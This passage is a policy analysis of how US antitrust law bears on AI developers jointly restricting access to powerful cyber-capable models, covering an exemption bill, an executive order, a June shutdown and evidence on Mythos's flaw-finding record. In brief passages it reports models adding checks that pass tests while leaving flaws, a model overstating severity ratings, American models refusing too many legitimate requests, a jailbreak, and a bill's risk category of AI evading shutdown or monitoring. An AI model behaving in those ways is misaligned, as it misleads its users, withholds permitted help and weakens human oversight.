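The plaintiffs' main difficulty is proving an agreement. Felstead cites the Supreme Court's decision in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) for the point that Section 1 doesn't apply to companies that merely watch each other and behave alike. Praising an essay doesn't commit a company to delaying a product, so the plaintiffs will need to explain what each company did commit to, such as which models it would hold back and for how long. Altman wrote of starting "the work of providing this confidence", which could as easily mean common safety tests as slower releases. Lehane's statement is more useful to them because it reveals weeks of private contact. But SpaceXAI was not among the companies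 he named, and companies can work together without agreeing to slow down.

Injury is also hard to prove. The plaintiffs sued six days after the alleged agreement, which left hardly any time for subscriptions to lose value. To win damages, they would have to compare the models they received with the better ones they would otherwise have had, which nobody has seen. An injunction is easier in this respect because it requires only a threatened loss. But each new model the four companies release while the case is pending will make a slowdown less believable.

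The court had apparently not ruled on any of these points by early December. Even if the case fails, it supports one argument for legislation, because a Justice Department promise not to sue would not have stopped these plaintiffs. Just Security gives this as a reason official guidance alone isn't enough.

### What the bill would permit

The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* would protect some cooperation against six kinds of risk:

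- China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, or an entity that one of them controls, steals, distils, develops or deploys AI in a way that significantly threatens national security.
- AI substantially helps someone to develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon.
- AI disrupts critical infrastructure, or makes its operators lose control of it, with a significant effect on security or public health.
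- AI substantially reduces the ability of its developer, its users or the government to monitor, contain or shut it down.
- AI improves itself or other AI in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of these outcomes.
- AI is vulnerable to unauthorised access that creates a substantial risk of any of these outcomes, or that benefits one of the four countries.

The weapons category would probably cover any model good enough at hacking to need an access programme. The bill is less helpful to a developer that only wants to stop an American competitor from distilling its model, because it treats such copying as unauthorised access, which counts only if it creates one of the listed dangers.

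Under the first part of the exemption, two or more organisations may exchange information or assistance, including software, hardware, data and staff, about a covered risk. They must act in good faith and exclusively for a security purpose, although the bill allows an "insubstantial" part for other purposes. Recipients must use the information for security and have reasonable internal controls against other uses. This part of the exemption doesn't permit price fixing, dividing up markets, monopolisation, boycotts or exchanges of price and cost information. It isn't limited to AI developers, so CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks could rely on it too.

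The second part allows organisations to agree to delay or limit the release, use, development, training or testing of AI, if their only purpose is to reduce covered risks. Before they start, they must notify the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division in writing of the specific risk and the scope of the restriction. They don't need approval, and the bill sets no waiting period and no maximum length for the restriction. This part goes well beyond the exemption that the Law Reform Institute drafted in May 2025, which, as Felstead quotes it, covered only information and assistance.

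The bill's list of things that remain forbidden, including boycotts, applies only to the part on information and assistance. Senator Adam Schiff's office leaves this out of its summary, which lists price fixing and boycotts among the things that stay illegal. The omission hardly matters for price fixing, which could never have security as its exclusive purpose. It matters more for boycotts, because the second part, on joint delays and limits, allows companies to keep certain people from using a model. The summary also says that companies must notify the Justice Department before "any coordinated action", but the bill requires notice only for joint delays and limits.

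The Justice Department would have to keep each notice secret and could use it only to seek an injunction under the Act. A small firm that lost access because of a joint restriction might therefore never learn from the government that an agreement existed.

Companies that claim the exemption in court must show that they more likely than not acted in good faith and exclusively for the purpose the bill allows. This burden of proof is the bill's strongest safeguard, since the companies hold the evidence about their own motives. It also makes the exemption less useful to a cautious lawyer, who can't be sure it applies until a judge or jury has examined those motives.

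The Attorney General could ask a court to stop conduct that violates antitrust law. The exemption would be no defence if the companies failed to prove their purpose, or if the Attorney General showed that their actions would probably increase the covered risks overall. But the Attorney General could not stop a sincere joint delay merely because it raised prices or shut out competitors. The Law Reform Institute's 2025 draft was stricter on this point, as it would have let both federal agencies seek an injunction against anticompetitive conduct that only the exemption made lawful.

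Nine members from both parties introduced the companion bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), on 23 July, and it went to the Judiciary Committee. Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, sponsor the Senate bill and, according to the Congressional Record, have also submitted an amendment to the defence bill for fiscal year 2027. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported in September that senators had at one point secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill, which Congress regards as must-pass legislation. Neither chamber appears to have passed the exemption bill itself.

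### A joint limited release under the bill

Suppose that the bill has become law and that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each finish a model that can break into most company networks without help. All three want to limit access to their models to vetted defenders for the first 90 days.

The three companies would name offensive cyber weapons, and perhaps distillation by Chinese labs, as the covered risks. They would write to the Antitrust Division describing the models, the 90-day limit and the kinds of users they planned to admit, and they could start the next day.

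The plan would require the companies to tell each other how capable their models were and roughly when each would be ready. The part on information probably covers the test results. Release dates are more sensitive, because a product manager at Google who knew OpenAI's schedule could plan around it. Each company would need to keep the dates within a small security team. The companies could not discuss with each other what they would charge the defenders.

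Suppose a security vendor that all three turned away sues for the contracts it lost. Under current law, it could allege an output restraint among direct competitors and ask the court to apply the per se rule. Under the bill, the companies could claim the exemption but would then have to prove their purpose. Test results would help, as would a plan to lift the limit once the main software makers had issued patches. An email in which a Google executive welcomed the 90 days because the next Gemini was running late would be very damaging. If such commercial reasons formed more than an insubstantial part of the plan, the companies would lose the exemption and face triple damages under the ordinary law.

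The vendor's chances would also depend on who chose the defenders. If the companies agreed only on the dates and each admitted its own partners, a vendor that failed with Anthropic could try OpenAI, whereas with a common list one refusal would shut it out everywhere. The bill might allow a common list, but the companies would have to show that it served only security. That would be fairly easy if they had excluded a firm that had leaked a client's data, but difficult if they had excluded a reputable firm that differed from those admitted only in competing with CrowdStrike.

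The Attorney General might intervene if circumstances changed. For example, if a Chinese company published an equally capable model on day 30, the restriction would mostly hold back defenders from then on, and a court could find that it increased the risk.

A fourth developer, SpaceXAI, could ruin the plan much sooner, because the bill would let it join but could not make it. If SpaceXAI sold a similar model to the public on day ten, the three companies would be in much the same position as Anthropic would have been acting alone.

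### Objections to an exemption

Some critics think the companies are using safety to get out of a law they dislike. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse and propose a way to structure safety talks until better leadership arrives in Washington. In The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), the law professor Zephyr Teachout objects that AI companies announce they are building catastrophically dangerous products and then ask for immunity from the laws against collusion. She sees the same pattern in their requests for a special AI regulator and for federal law to override state laws.

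The companies approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them slow development together, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The Trump administration's term "moat-digging" means that established firms are trying to protect themselves from competitors. Fortune reported that President Trump has also rejected the companies' calls for regulation. But the administration does support some cooperation, and in April it promised to help companies coordinate against distillation.

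The sponsors answer such criticism by saying that their bill is targeted. Senator Adam Schiff's office stresses that companies must prove they qualify for the exemption, and that they remain liable for bad faith and for anything outside the covered risks. Just Security adds that both small and large developers could use the exemption, and that abuse is highly unlikely.

The bill is narrower than a general exemption for slowing down, because companies would have to tie each joint delay to a listed risk. But the list includes loss of control over AI and self-improving AI, and the bill covers development and training as well as release. Companies that wanted a fairly general slowdown could probably describe it as a response to one of those risks.

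The "moat" criticism fits some kinds of cooperation better than others. If the leading developers slow down together, everyone else has more time to catch up. Anthropic itself has warned that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up. The criticism is more convincing when applied to a joint limited release that gives large partners an early advantage, or to leading developers that share security help only with each other. Small companies gain little from a right to cooperate if nobody invites them. The sponsors' list of supporters includes Google, which won't reassure the critics, but it also includes Encode AI and an information-sharing group for the health sector.

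One expert consulted by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce predicted that a single exemption from Congress for every case would be incoherent. Another predicted that changes in technology would soon make it obsolete, whereas the agencies could amend or withdraw guidance more easily. At least one expert was willing to consider an exemption for explicit coordination. Another opposed any exemption and wanted the government to regulate AI in advance, arguing that the major developers had shown they lack the right incentives.

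Felstead doesn't want a general exemption either. He would prefer a narrow mechanism with conditions that stop companies from using it as cover for ordinary collusion. He thinks the cleanest solution would be a law requiring developers to stop work when a model passes specified danger thresholds, though he doesn't expect one soon. Companies obeying such a law wouldn't be conspiring, so they would need no exemption, but Congress would have to set the thresholds.

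## The view that government or an independent body should decide who gets access

An antitrust exemption would leave developers in charge of who gets a restricted model. The fourth view is that they have too much at stake to make that choice. For example, Anthropic decides whether its competitors may build vulnerability scanners on Mythos, and no developer's published rules let a refused applicant appeal to an outsider. Even an honest reviewer at a developer has no duty to consider how a refusal affects competition among browsers or a town whose water utility was too small for the developer to notice.

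Hardly anyone has developed this view into a full proposal. Parts of it appear in an executive order, some letters of protest and one sentence in Anthropic's announcement of Glasswing.

### A public authority or an independent body

Congress could let a public authority order Anthropic to admit an applicant, require the authority to publish its reasons, and allow courts to review them. An independent body, such as a non-profit that vets security firms, would have only the powers that developers gave it by contract, and a developer that disliked its decisions could leave. But the President would have less influence over it than over a public authority, and it could have foreign members.

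A government regulator and an independent body would also affect antitrust risk differently. In *Trinko*, the Supreme Court was reluctant to let antitrust law interfere partly because regulators already policed Verizon's treatment of its competitors. If a regulator had to protect firms excluded from Mythos, a small browser maker could complain to it but might lose its chance of winning triple damages in court. An independent body could increase the risk. Anthropic acts unilaterally when it turns down a security vendor, but if a board that included CrowdStrike and Microsoft did so, the vendor's competitors would be making a joint decision, much as members of the Associated Press did. The body would have to be independent of the partners as well as the developers, and the risk would also depend heavily on its admission rules.

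Some limited independent vetting already exists. Anthropic accepts accreditation from outside schemes such as CREST, which assesses security-testing firms, as evidence that an applicant for Red Team Access is genuine. Developers could go further and each treat such accreditation as sufficient. One of the antitrust experts consulted by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce thought a standard-setting organisation might address safety concerns within current antitrust law.

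### Executive Order 14409

The US government took a first step towards a public role on 2 June, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) introduces the term "covered frontier model" for a model whose cyber capabilities pass a certain threshold. Officials were to develop a classified test and set the threshold, and the National Security Agency (NSA) director decides which models qualify.

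The order also gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could do three things:

- ask the government whether a model it is developing is covered;
- let the government examine a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners";
- work with the government to select the trusted partners that get early access.

The 30 days therefore come before the first partners receive the model, not just before the public does. An earlier version of the order allowed 90 days, according to *New AI Executive Order*, a note from the law firm Jenner & Block (Cooper, Cease and colleagues, 2026). The administration withdrew that version when technology executives were already at the White House for the signing.

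The order doesn't settle who decides if a developer and the government disagree about a partner. It sets two aims for early access, secure innovation and stronger cybersecurity for critical infrastructure, and it doesn't mention competition. Another provision tells the Department of Homeland Security to help provide access to security tools, including covered models where appropriate, for operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. That provision is nearly the opposite of Glasswing's approach, which favoured organisations whose failure could affect more than 100 million people. It is probably the best argument for a public role, because a government can decide to protect a rural hospital that no developer would prioritise.

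The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the order relies on existing budgets, so it is unclear where the money for expanded tools and services would come from. The service also warns that a voluntary scheme leaves gaps if major developers stay out.

The order disclaims any licensing or approval requirement for new models. It also creates no rights that anyone can assert against the government in court, so a browser maker left off a list of trusted partners couldn't sue under it.

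### The June shutdown

Ten days after the order, the government showed that it also had a much stronger power. The law firm HSF Kramer and a letter from five senators, published by Senator Schiff's office (2026), give the main events:

- 9 June: Anthropic released the two models, having already shown the government a preview and worked with officials to reduce the risks.
- 12 June: The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from both models, including those working inside the United States. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone in the world.
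- 26 June: After private negotiations, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a limited set of trusted partners. OpenAI began its own limited release of GPT-5.6 the same day.
- 30 June: The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models, 18 days after imposing them.

The department at first cited an undisclosed national security concern. The senators write that officials later described the concern as a narrow jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. According to HSF Kramer, no government had previously used export controls to restrict foreign access to a frontier model.

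From 26 to 30 June, the US government had something close to control over who could use Mythos. Before the directive, a firm that Anthropic had not admitted to Mythos could still use Fable. During those four days, approved partners had Mythos and everyone else had neither model. The government widened the gap between partners and their competitors without publishing how it decided who was a trusted partner.

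The episode also gives developers reason to doubt that the executive order's "voluntary" review is optional in practice. HSF Kramer argues that the threat of sudden export controls makes it risky to stay out of the review. But Anthropic had cooperated before the release and still got the directive, so taking part may not offer much protection either.

### The senators' letter and the unpublished framework

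On 3 August five Democratic senators, Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Christopher Coons and Mark Kelly, wrote to six senior officials about what they called an "ad hoc and unpredictable approach". They accepted that the government may have had real security concerns, but complained that nobody could tell what the rules were. They made nine requests for information.

They asked for the standards for restricting a model, the legal powers behind any restriction, and the names of the agencies and officials who decide. They also asked how the government would treat developers with comparable models consistently, whether outside experts could take part in the testing, and whether an affected company would get notice, a chance to submit technical evidence, a timetable and some form of appeal. In the longer run, they want Congress to put the process into law.

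The letter is mostly about developers and their existing customers. An appeal open to "affected companies" would have helped Anthropic in June, but it might not help a security vendor that the government and Anthropic had together left off a partner list, unless the rules also counted that vendor as affected.

The day after the letter, the administration presented its framework at a White House meeting with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others. The companies agreed to the framework, and the administration said it wouldn't publish it (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*). The list of trusted partners is also secret. According to people who described the framework to reporters, it covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk, but doesn't clearly define either condition. Under the framework,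 developers should submit a model when it is nearly ready to launch. The government would then keep it in a high-security environment, with detailed records of access and limits on use by the developer's own staff.

The framework seems to leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download. This could help smaller developers, because they would not have to wait for a review, but some of them fear that customers will prefer closed models because the government appears to have approved them. That fear is reasonable if banks and hospitals start asking suppliers whether a model has been reviewed, though so far it is only a prediction.

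The senators had asked for a response within 30 days. It isn't clear whether they got one, but the framework was still secret on 9 September, when 28 organisations asked the President to publish it. Their letter, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), organised by the AI policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), warns that rules shared only with the largest companies could entrench those companies' models and let them capture their regulator. The signatories range from Americans for Prosperity, a conservative group, to the Center for American Progress and Public Citizen on the left. They accept that parts of the framework may need to stay confidential.

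### Other bodies and their status

Anthropic and the US government already jointly review applications for Specialized Access, Anthropic's tier for attacks on critical systems. Anthropic doesn't specify in its rules which agency takes part or whether the government can veto an applicant. If officials only advise, a refusal is still Anthropic's own decision, and an excluded firm could challenge it like any other.

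In April, Anthropic suggested an independent body that would bring together private and public organisations. The proposal has made little progress, and Anthropic's October update to the Glasswing page did not announce such a body.

The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI information sharing and analysis centre under the Department of Homeland Security. Banks, hospitals and electricity companies already have such centres, whose members warn each other about attacks. The government doesn't appear to have opened the AI centre. The closest equivalent is the clearinghouse required by Executive Order 14409, a group in which AI developers and operators of essential services coordinate their search for software flaws. The White House announced it in July, according to a Reuters report carried by Claims Journal, *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White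 House Says* (2026). The group includes developers of open-source models, but the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, didn't name them. Its announced job is to share findings and avoid duplicated work, not to distribute models.

The same month, Hersman (2026) proposed an AI threat fusion centre in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*. Fusion centres pool intelligence, so one for AI could help officials see which defenders most urgently need a restricted model, but someone else would still have to decide who gets it.

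In October, Trump announced an AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force. It will coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, critical infrastructure and civil society groups, according to Geller (2026), in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*. Public discussion of the group has left out the Department of Homeland Security's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). In November, Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, reported that experts worry the group could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without CISA. This matters for access because the June order was to reach rural hospitals and local utilities through CISA. On 12 November, the task force discussed standards for developers and ways to encourage companies to report AI-powered attacks, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs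 Reporting* (2026).

The White House accord of 29 September has little direct bearing on access. Six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, committed to internal controls, an internal team that checks those controls, outside audits and oversight by an independent board committee, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). None of these determines who may use a model. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices for AI safety, which could eventually produce common rules on access. Trump called the accord morally binding, which raises the question of what legal protection a president's encouragement gives.

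### Why official encouragement doesn't give immunity

The leading case is *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940). In the mid-1930s, several large oil companies agreed to buy surplus gasoline from independent refiners to keep it from pushing down prices. When the government prosecuted them, they argued that federal officials had known about the buying and had encouraged such efforts under a New Deal law, the National Industrial Recovery Act. The Supreme Court upheld the convictions. It held that officials' knowledge, or even their tacit approval, gave no immunity, because Congress had set a procedure for obtaining immunity that the companies hadn't followed.

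Suppose an official asked Anthropic, OpenAI and Google at one meeting to give their next models to the same hundred partners first, and all three agreed. A security vendor missing from the list could sue, and the companies couldn't defend themselves just by saying that an official had asked. They would be in a better position if the government had ordered them to do it. Nobody could sensibly call Anthropic's shutdown on 12 June a conspiracy, because the company was obeying a directive. The executive order, by contrast, has a clause stating that nothing in its framework is mandatory. The clause protects developers from a licensing system, but it also means they can't argue that the government left them no choice.

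Government encouragement still has some value as evidence. Under the rule of reason, a request from the NSA would support a developer's claim that it restricted a model for security reasons. A developer that follows official advice on its own hasn't agreed to anything with a competitor, so the antitrust risk comes mainly when several developers accept the same advice together.

The antitrust agencies haven't approved the White House's initiatives, and even their approval wouldn't stop other plaintiffs from suing. In September, a top US official said that enforcers needed to hear more about possible collaborations on AI safety before deciding whether they were a problem, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*.

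### Voluntary agreements under the Defense Production Act

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial mobilisation, could cover some joint decisions on access. It lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements among companies, including competitors, and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. Most of the Act expires if Congress does not renew it, but section 708 remains in force unless Congress has changed the termination clause that exempts it.

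The procedure begins with a finding that conditions may pose a direct threat to national defence or preparedness. The Act defines national defence broadly enough to include protecting critical infrastructure, so a model that could break into power grids would probably justify such a finding. The sponsoring agency then develops the agreement with the companies at meetings that officials supervise and record. Before the agreement can take effect, the agency must certify that it is necessary. The Attorney General, after consulting the head of the Federal Trade Commission, must also find that no less anticompetitive agreement could reasonably achieve the same purpose. The government publishes this finding in the Federal Register. An agreement lasts up to five years and is renewable.

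A company sued under federal or similar state antitrust laws can then raise a defence. It has to show that it acted to develop or carry out the agreement and followed the statute and the agreement's terms. The defence fails if the plaintiff shows that the company acted in order to violate antitrust law.

Under such an agreement, the three developers in the example could adopt a common list of first partners. The vendor left off the list would at least know that the agreement existed and could have objected while officials were drafting it. The exemption bill now in the Senate would give the vendor much less chance to learn of an agreement or object to it, because the Justice Department would keep the companies' notice secret.

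But section 708 is slow. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used it during the Covid-19 pandemic to let makers and distributors of medical supplies coordinate, and that agreement took effect in August 2020, about five months after the national emergency began. If developers waited five months to restrict a model, a competitor might release something similar in the meantime. The government could avoid this delay by preparing a standing agreement before the next dangerous model arrives. Executive Order 14409 doesn't mention section 708 or antitrust law.

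### Secrecy, political favour, delay and foreign users

The government has good reason to keep its cyber test secret. Attackers could learn from a published test which skills officials worry about, and developers could train their models to stay just below the threshold. This doesn't justify keeping the criteria for choosing partners secret. Anthropic publishes a description of the evidence it wants from a penetration-testing firm, including the age of its business registration, and this hasn't obviously helped criminals. Private companies have been more open about their criteria than the government that might take over these decisions.

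Political favour is harder to rule out. The National (2026) reports that Trump called Anthropic a "radical left" and "woke" company and ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology after the company refused to remove protections from it. The government also designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which Anthropic has challenged in court. A company in Anthropic's position would have reason to doubt that officials were judging its models, or its choice of partners, on their merits. There is no public proof that the June directive was a punishment, and two weeks later the government also asked OpenAI to limit a release. But the government made that request after discussions, whereas it gave Anthropic an order with 90 minutes to comply.

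Representative Lori Trahan has co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, which would put oversight of frontier AI in a civilian-led federal framework. According to Nolan, she argues that this oversight belongs in a civilian agency where people can question it. A civilian agency would be more open than the NSA, though a president can pressure civilian agencies too. Published standards, consistent treatment and an appeal, which the senators requested, would probably do more to limit favouritism than moving the decision to another department.

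Britain's AI Security Institute estimated that closed models lead downloadable ones by four to seven months. If so, a full 30-day review could use up between a seventh and a quarter of the defenders' head start. The developer may also lose some use of its own model during the review. Shortening the review has a drawback too, since the Congressional Research Service notes that the period may be too short to identify the risks. The delay would do less harm if trusted partners could begin urgent repairs while officials finished testing, but the executive order gives the government access first.

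Foreign users have the most reason to worry about a US authority. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued the US government in June over losing access to Anthropic's models. The directive also covered foreign engineers working for American companies, including any who were fixing the flaws that Mythos had found. The five senators fear that such interruptions will push customers towards Chinese models. They write that OpenAI's models broke into another company's network during a test in July, and that the victim used a Chinese model to investigate because American models refused too many of its requests.

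Anthropic had extended Glasswing to organisations in more than 15 countries by the time of the directive, and an American regulator would have no duty to most of them. An international body could consider their interests, but it couldn't overrule a US export control. Any body deciding who may use Mythos could choose only among those the Commerce Department allowed Anthropic to serve.

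## How much advantage access gives, and for how long

An excluded firm that sues under the rule of reason has to show harm to competition in a defined market, not just to itself, regardless of who picks the restricted model's users. In *American Express* the Supreme Court accepted two kinds of proof. A plaintiff can show actual effects, such as higher prices, lower output or poorer quality, or it can show that the defendant has market power and add some evidence that the restraint harms competition. With Mythos, both kinds of proof depend on how much the partners' work improved and how long everyone else had to wait.

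### Models, security services and the products they secure

A market includes the products that buyers treat as substitutes. Economists often test this by imagining that one company sold all of them and raised the price by about 5%. If the increase would lose money because too many buyers would switch to something else, the market must include more products.

A plaintiff would have trouble basing a case on the market for frontier models in general. In August the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, Andrew Ferguson, called competition among developers "pretty ferocious" and said that the cost of building a competitive model seemed to be falling, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). A market for unfiltered models that can do advanced security work would suit the plaintiff better, since it had very few sellers in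 the spring. But Anthropic now charges approved customers about a third of what it charged for Mythos Preview, and prices don't usually fall like that where competition is weak. A more basic difficulty is that a browser maker wants to buy a model, so Anthropic doesn't weaken any competing developer by turning it away.

In the market for security services, an excluded vendor competes with partners for the same contracts. If only some vendors can get a tool that clients have come to expect, clients have fewer credible firms to choose from and may pay more. Access could also affect competition in the market for the product that a partner secures, such as a browser, an operating system or a bank account. Security is only one of the things these buyers want, so a large advantage in finding flaws may win few customers.

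### What the partners found

Anthropic reported that by 22 May the roughly 50 organisations then in Glasswing had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Most had found hundreds each, and several said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Anthropic gave totals and a few examples instead of a list, because the software industry usually keeps a flaw private for up to 90 days while users install a fix. So outsiders can't check the total, and Anthropic didn't explain how the partners had rated severity.

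The ratings matter because Claude tends to overstate how serious flaws are. In a separate scan of open-source projects, outside security firms checked 1,752 flaws that Mythos had rated high or critical. They confirmed that 90.6% were real, but only 62.4% were high or critical. Patrick Garrity, who tracks the project for the security company VulnCheck, reported a wider gap in September in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026). Among flaws with both ratings, Claude had rated 91.5% high or critical, while the software's maintainers had rated only 51.3% that way. If the partners mostly relied on the model's own ratings, their true total of high or critical flaws might be nearer 6,000, which would still be a lot.

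Some individual results are more informative. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, and its team thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers do. One Palo Alto Networks release contained more than five times the usual number of patches. At one partner bank, Mythos helped stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer, and a competing bank's customers would notice if they lacked that protection.

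Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6, a public model. This is the closest thing to a direct comparison, although Mozilla may have searched harder the second time. However, the evidence would be awkward for an excluded browser maker that sued, because Mozilla is a smaller competitor of Apple, Google and Microsoft and still got the model. It was not even among the eleven launch partners that Anthropic named. The plaintiff would have to explain how competition suffered when Mozilla could still compete using the model.

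### What got fixed

A partner gains little from knowing about a flaw until someone repairs it. The public record on repairs covers only open-source software. By 22 May, maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic estimated it had reported to them. Anthropic noted that it was still early in the 90-day period and that some patches appear unannounced. It also admitted that it was adding to the load on already overworked maintainers, some of whom had asked it to slow down.

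Five months later the position looked worse. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) analyses Anthropic's public ledger as of 2 November. Of 37,966 findings, Anthropic had made 7,349 public and marked 217 of those as fixed, only 15 more than in early September. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that, of the rest of the public findings, 4,866 were with maintainers, 193 were waiting to be sent, 1,654 were duplicates, and 419 had been withdrawn by Anthropic. On those figures, maintainers had fixed about 4% of what Anthropic had reported to them.

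That percentage probably makes Glasswing look worse than it is. Garrity noticed that Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 patched flaws in September, while its ledger listed 202. VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities, has traced 442 entries in the public catalogue of flaws to Anthropic. Many of the reports may not describe real flaws, because Anthropic sent nearly 5,000 of them unchecked to maintainers who had asked for everything. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, got 45 reports. Of the 34 he had looked at by early November, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were minor.

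The ledger's more important limit for an antitrust case is that it leaves out whatever partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly patch in their own products, as KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out. Those are the repairs that a partner gets and its competitor doesn't. Companies probably make them faster than volunteers would. In the three weeks after Anthropic released its scanner, Claude Security, customers used it to patch over 2,100 flaws, and Anthropic attributed the speed to customers fixing their own code instead of waiting for volunteers. But those customers used Opus 4.7, a public model, so an excluded firm could have done the same.

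Access also does not replace good engineers. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, with the looser safeguards that each developer gives approved users, to repair six serious and complicated flaws. Both models seldom produced a patch that closed every known line of attack without changing how the program behaved. They often fixed only some of the vulnerable code, or added a check that passed the tests but left the cause in place. The experiment did not include Mythos. If Mythos has similar weaknesses, a large partner with hundreds of security engineers will get far more out of it than a small one, and some of the apparent advantage of access is due to the partner's size.

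### Shared code and private code

Many of the repairs help competitors as much as partners. Mythos found a flaw in wolfSSL, a cryptography library used by billions of devices, that would have let an attacker convincingly fake a bank's website. The patch protects a bank outside Glasswing just as well as it protects JPMorganChase. The same is true of a repair to the Linux kernel.

Anthropic has expanded its support for open-source security. In August it set aside $35 million in credits for this work, and since October it has offered free, regular scans by its strongest models to any open-source project that joins, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). By then Anthropic had found over 29,000 possible flaws but reviewed only about 6,000, so the service leaves much of the checking to maintainers.

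Some of the know-how has spread too. Cisco published the specification for a system like the one it uses to test its software, and Anthropic gives qualifying customers' security teams, on request, the tools that partners used with Mythos.

A repair in a partner's own product, by contrast, helps customers who never had Mythos. If Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, the hospitals and shops that run Windows are safer. A company that sells a competing operating system gains nothing from the fix, because its flaws are in its own code. A court would have to treat the safer Windows as a benefit to buyers. The competitor would need to show that buyers lost more in some other way, for example because it had to leave the market and Microsoft then raised its prices.

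The duplicates in the ledger may also help the defence. They rose from two in September to well over 1,600 in November, and VulnCheck thinks other people found and fixed the same flaws while Anthropic's reports were still in the queue. If those people used public models, Mythos wasn't needed to find the flaws. But they could equally have been partners who also had access to Mythos, and the ledger doesn't show which.

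### How far Mythos exceeded public models

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos Preview in April on a simulated attack that it estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. The attack had 32 steps, from exploring a company's network to taking it over. Mythos completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16. The simulated company had nobody defending it, so the test doesn't show how either model would do against a well-run security team.

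The most careful comparison is *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The review separates the skill of finding a flaw from the skill of exploiting it, which means working out how to use a known flaw to take control of a program.

Epoch AI combined the results of about fifteen tests and found that Mythos Preview was roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 at exploiting flaws, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Others had reported a tie. In May, for example, outside testing suggested that OpenAI's restricted GPT-5.5-Cyber was as powerful as Mythos, according to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026). Epoch AI explains that some comparisons with GPT-5.5 used an earlier, weaker version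 of Mythos, and others used tests on which both models scored close to the maximum.

The advantage is much less certain for finding flaws. Twenty-one large organisations disclosed 142% more serious vulnerabilities in April than their 2025 average, and 262% more in May. But partners were using credits from Anthropic, and an older model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. When Mythos examined curl, which other AI tools had already searched, it found one minor vulnerability. Epoch AI concludes that Mythos's advantage here is probably in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws matter.

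Exclusion affects firms unequally, depending on whether they need to find flaws or exploit them. A browser maker mostly needs to find and repair its own flaws, which public models could already do well. A penetration-testing firm needs working exploits to prove to a client that an attacker could get in, and Mythos was far better than public models at producing them. The testing firm therefore has much stronger evidence that exclusion put it at a disadvantage.

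A high test score isn't the same as an advantage with customers. Isaac Evans, who runs the software security firm Semgrep, called Mythos "a real technical advance" but thought the reaction to it went beyond what anyone knew about its effect in practice (Insurance Journal, *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated*, 2026). Evans was talking about governments' fear of attackers, but a judge might have the same doubt about a vendor's claim of lost sales.

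### How quickly other models caught up

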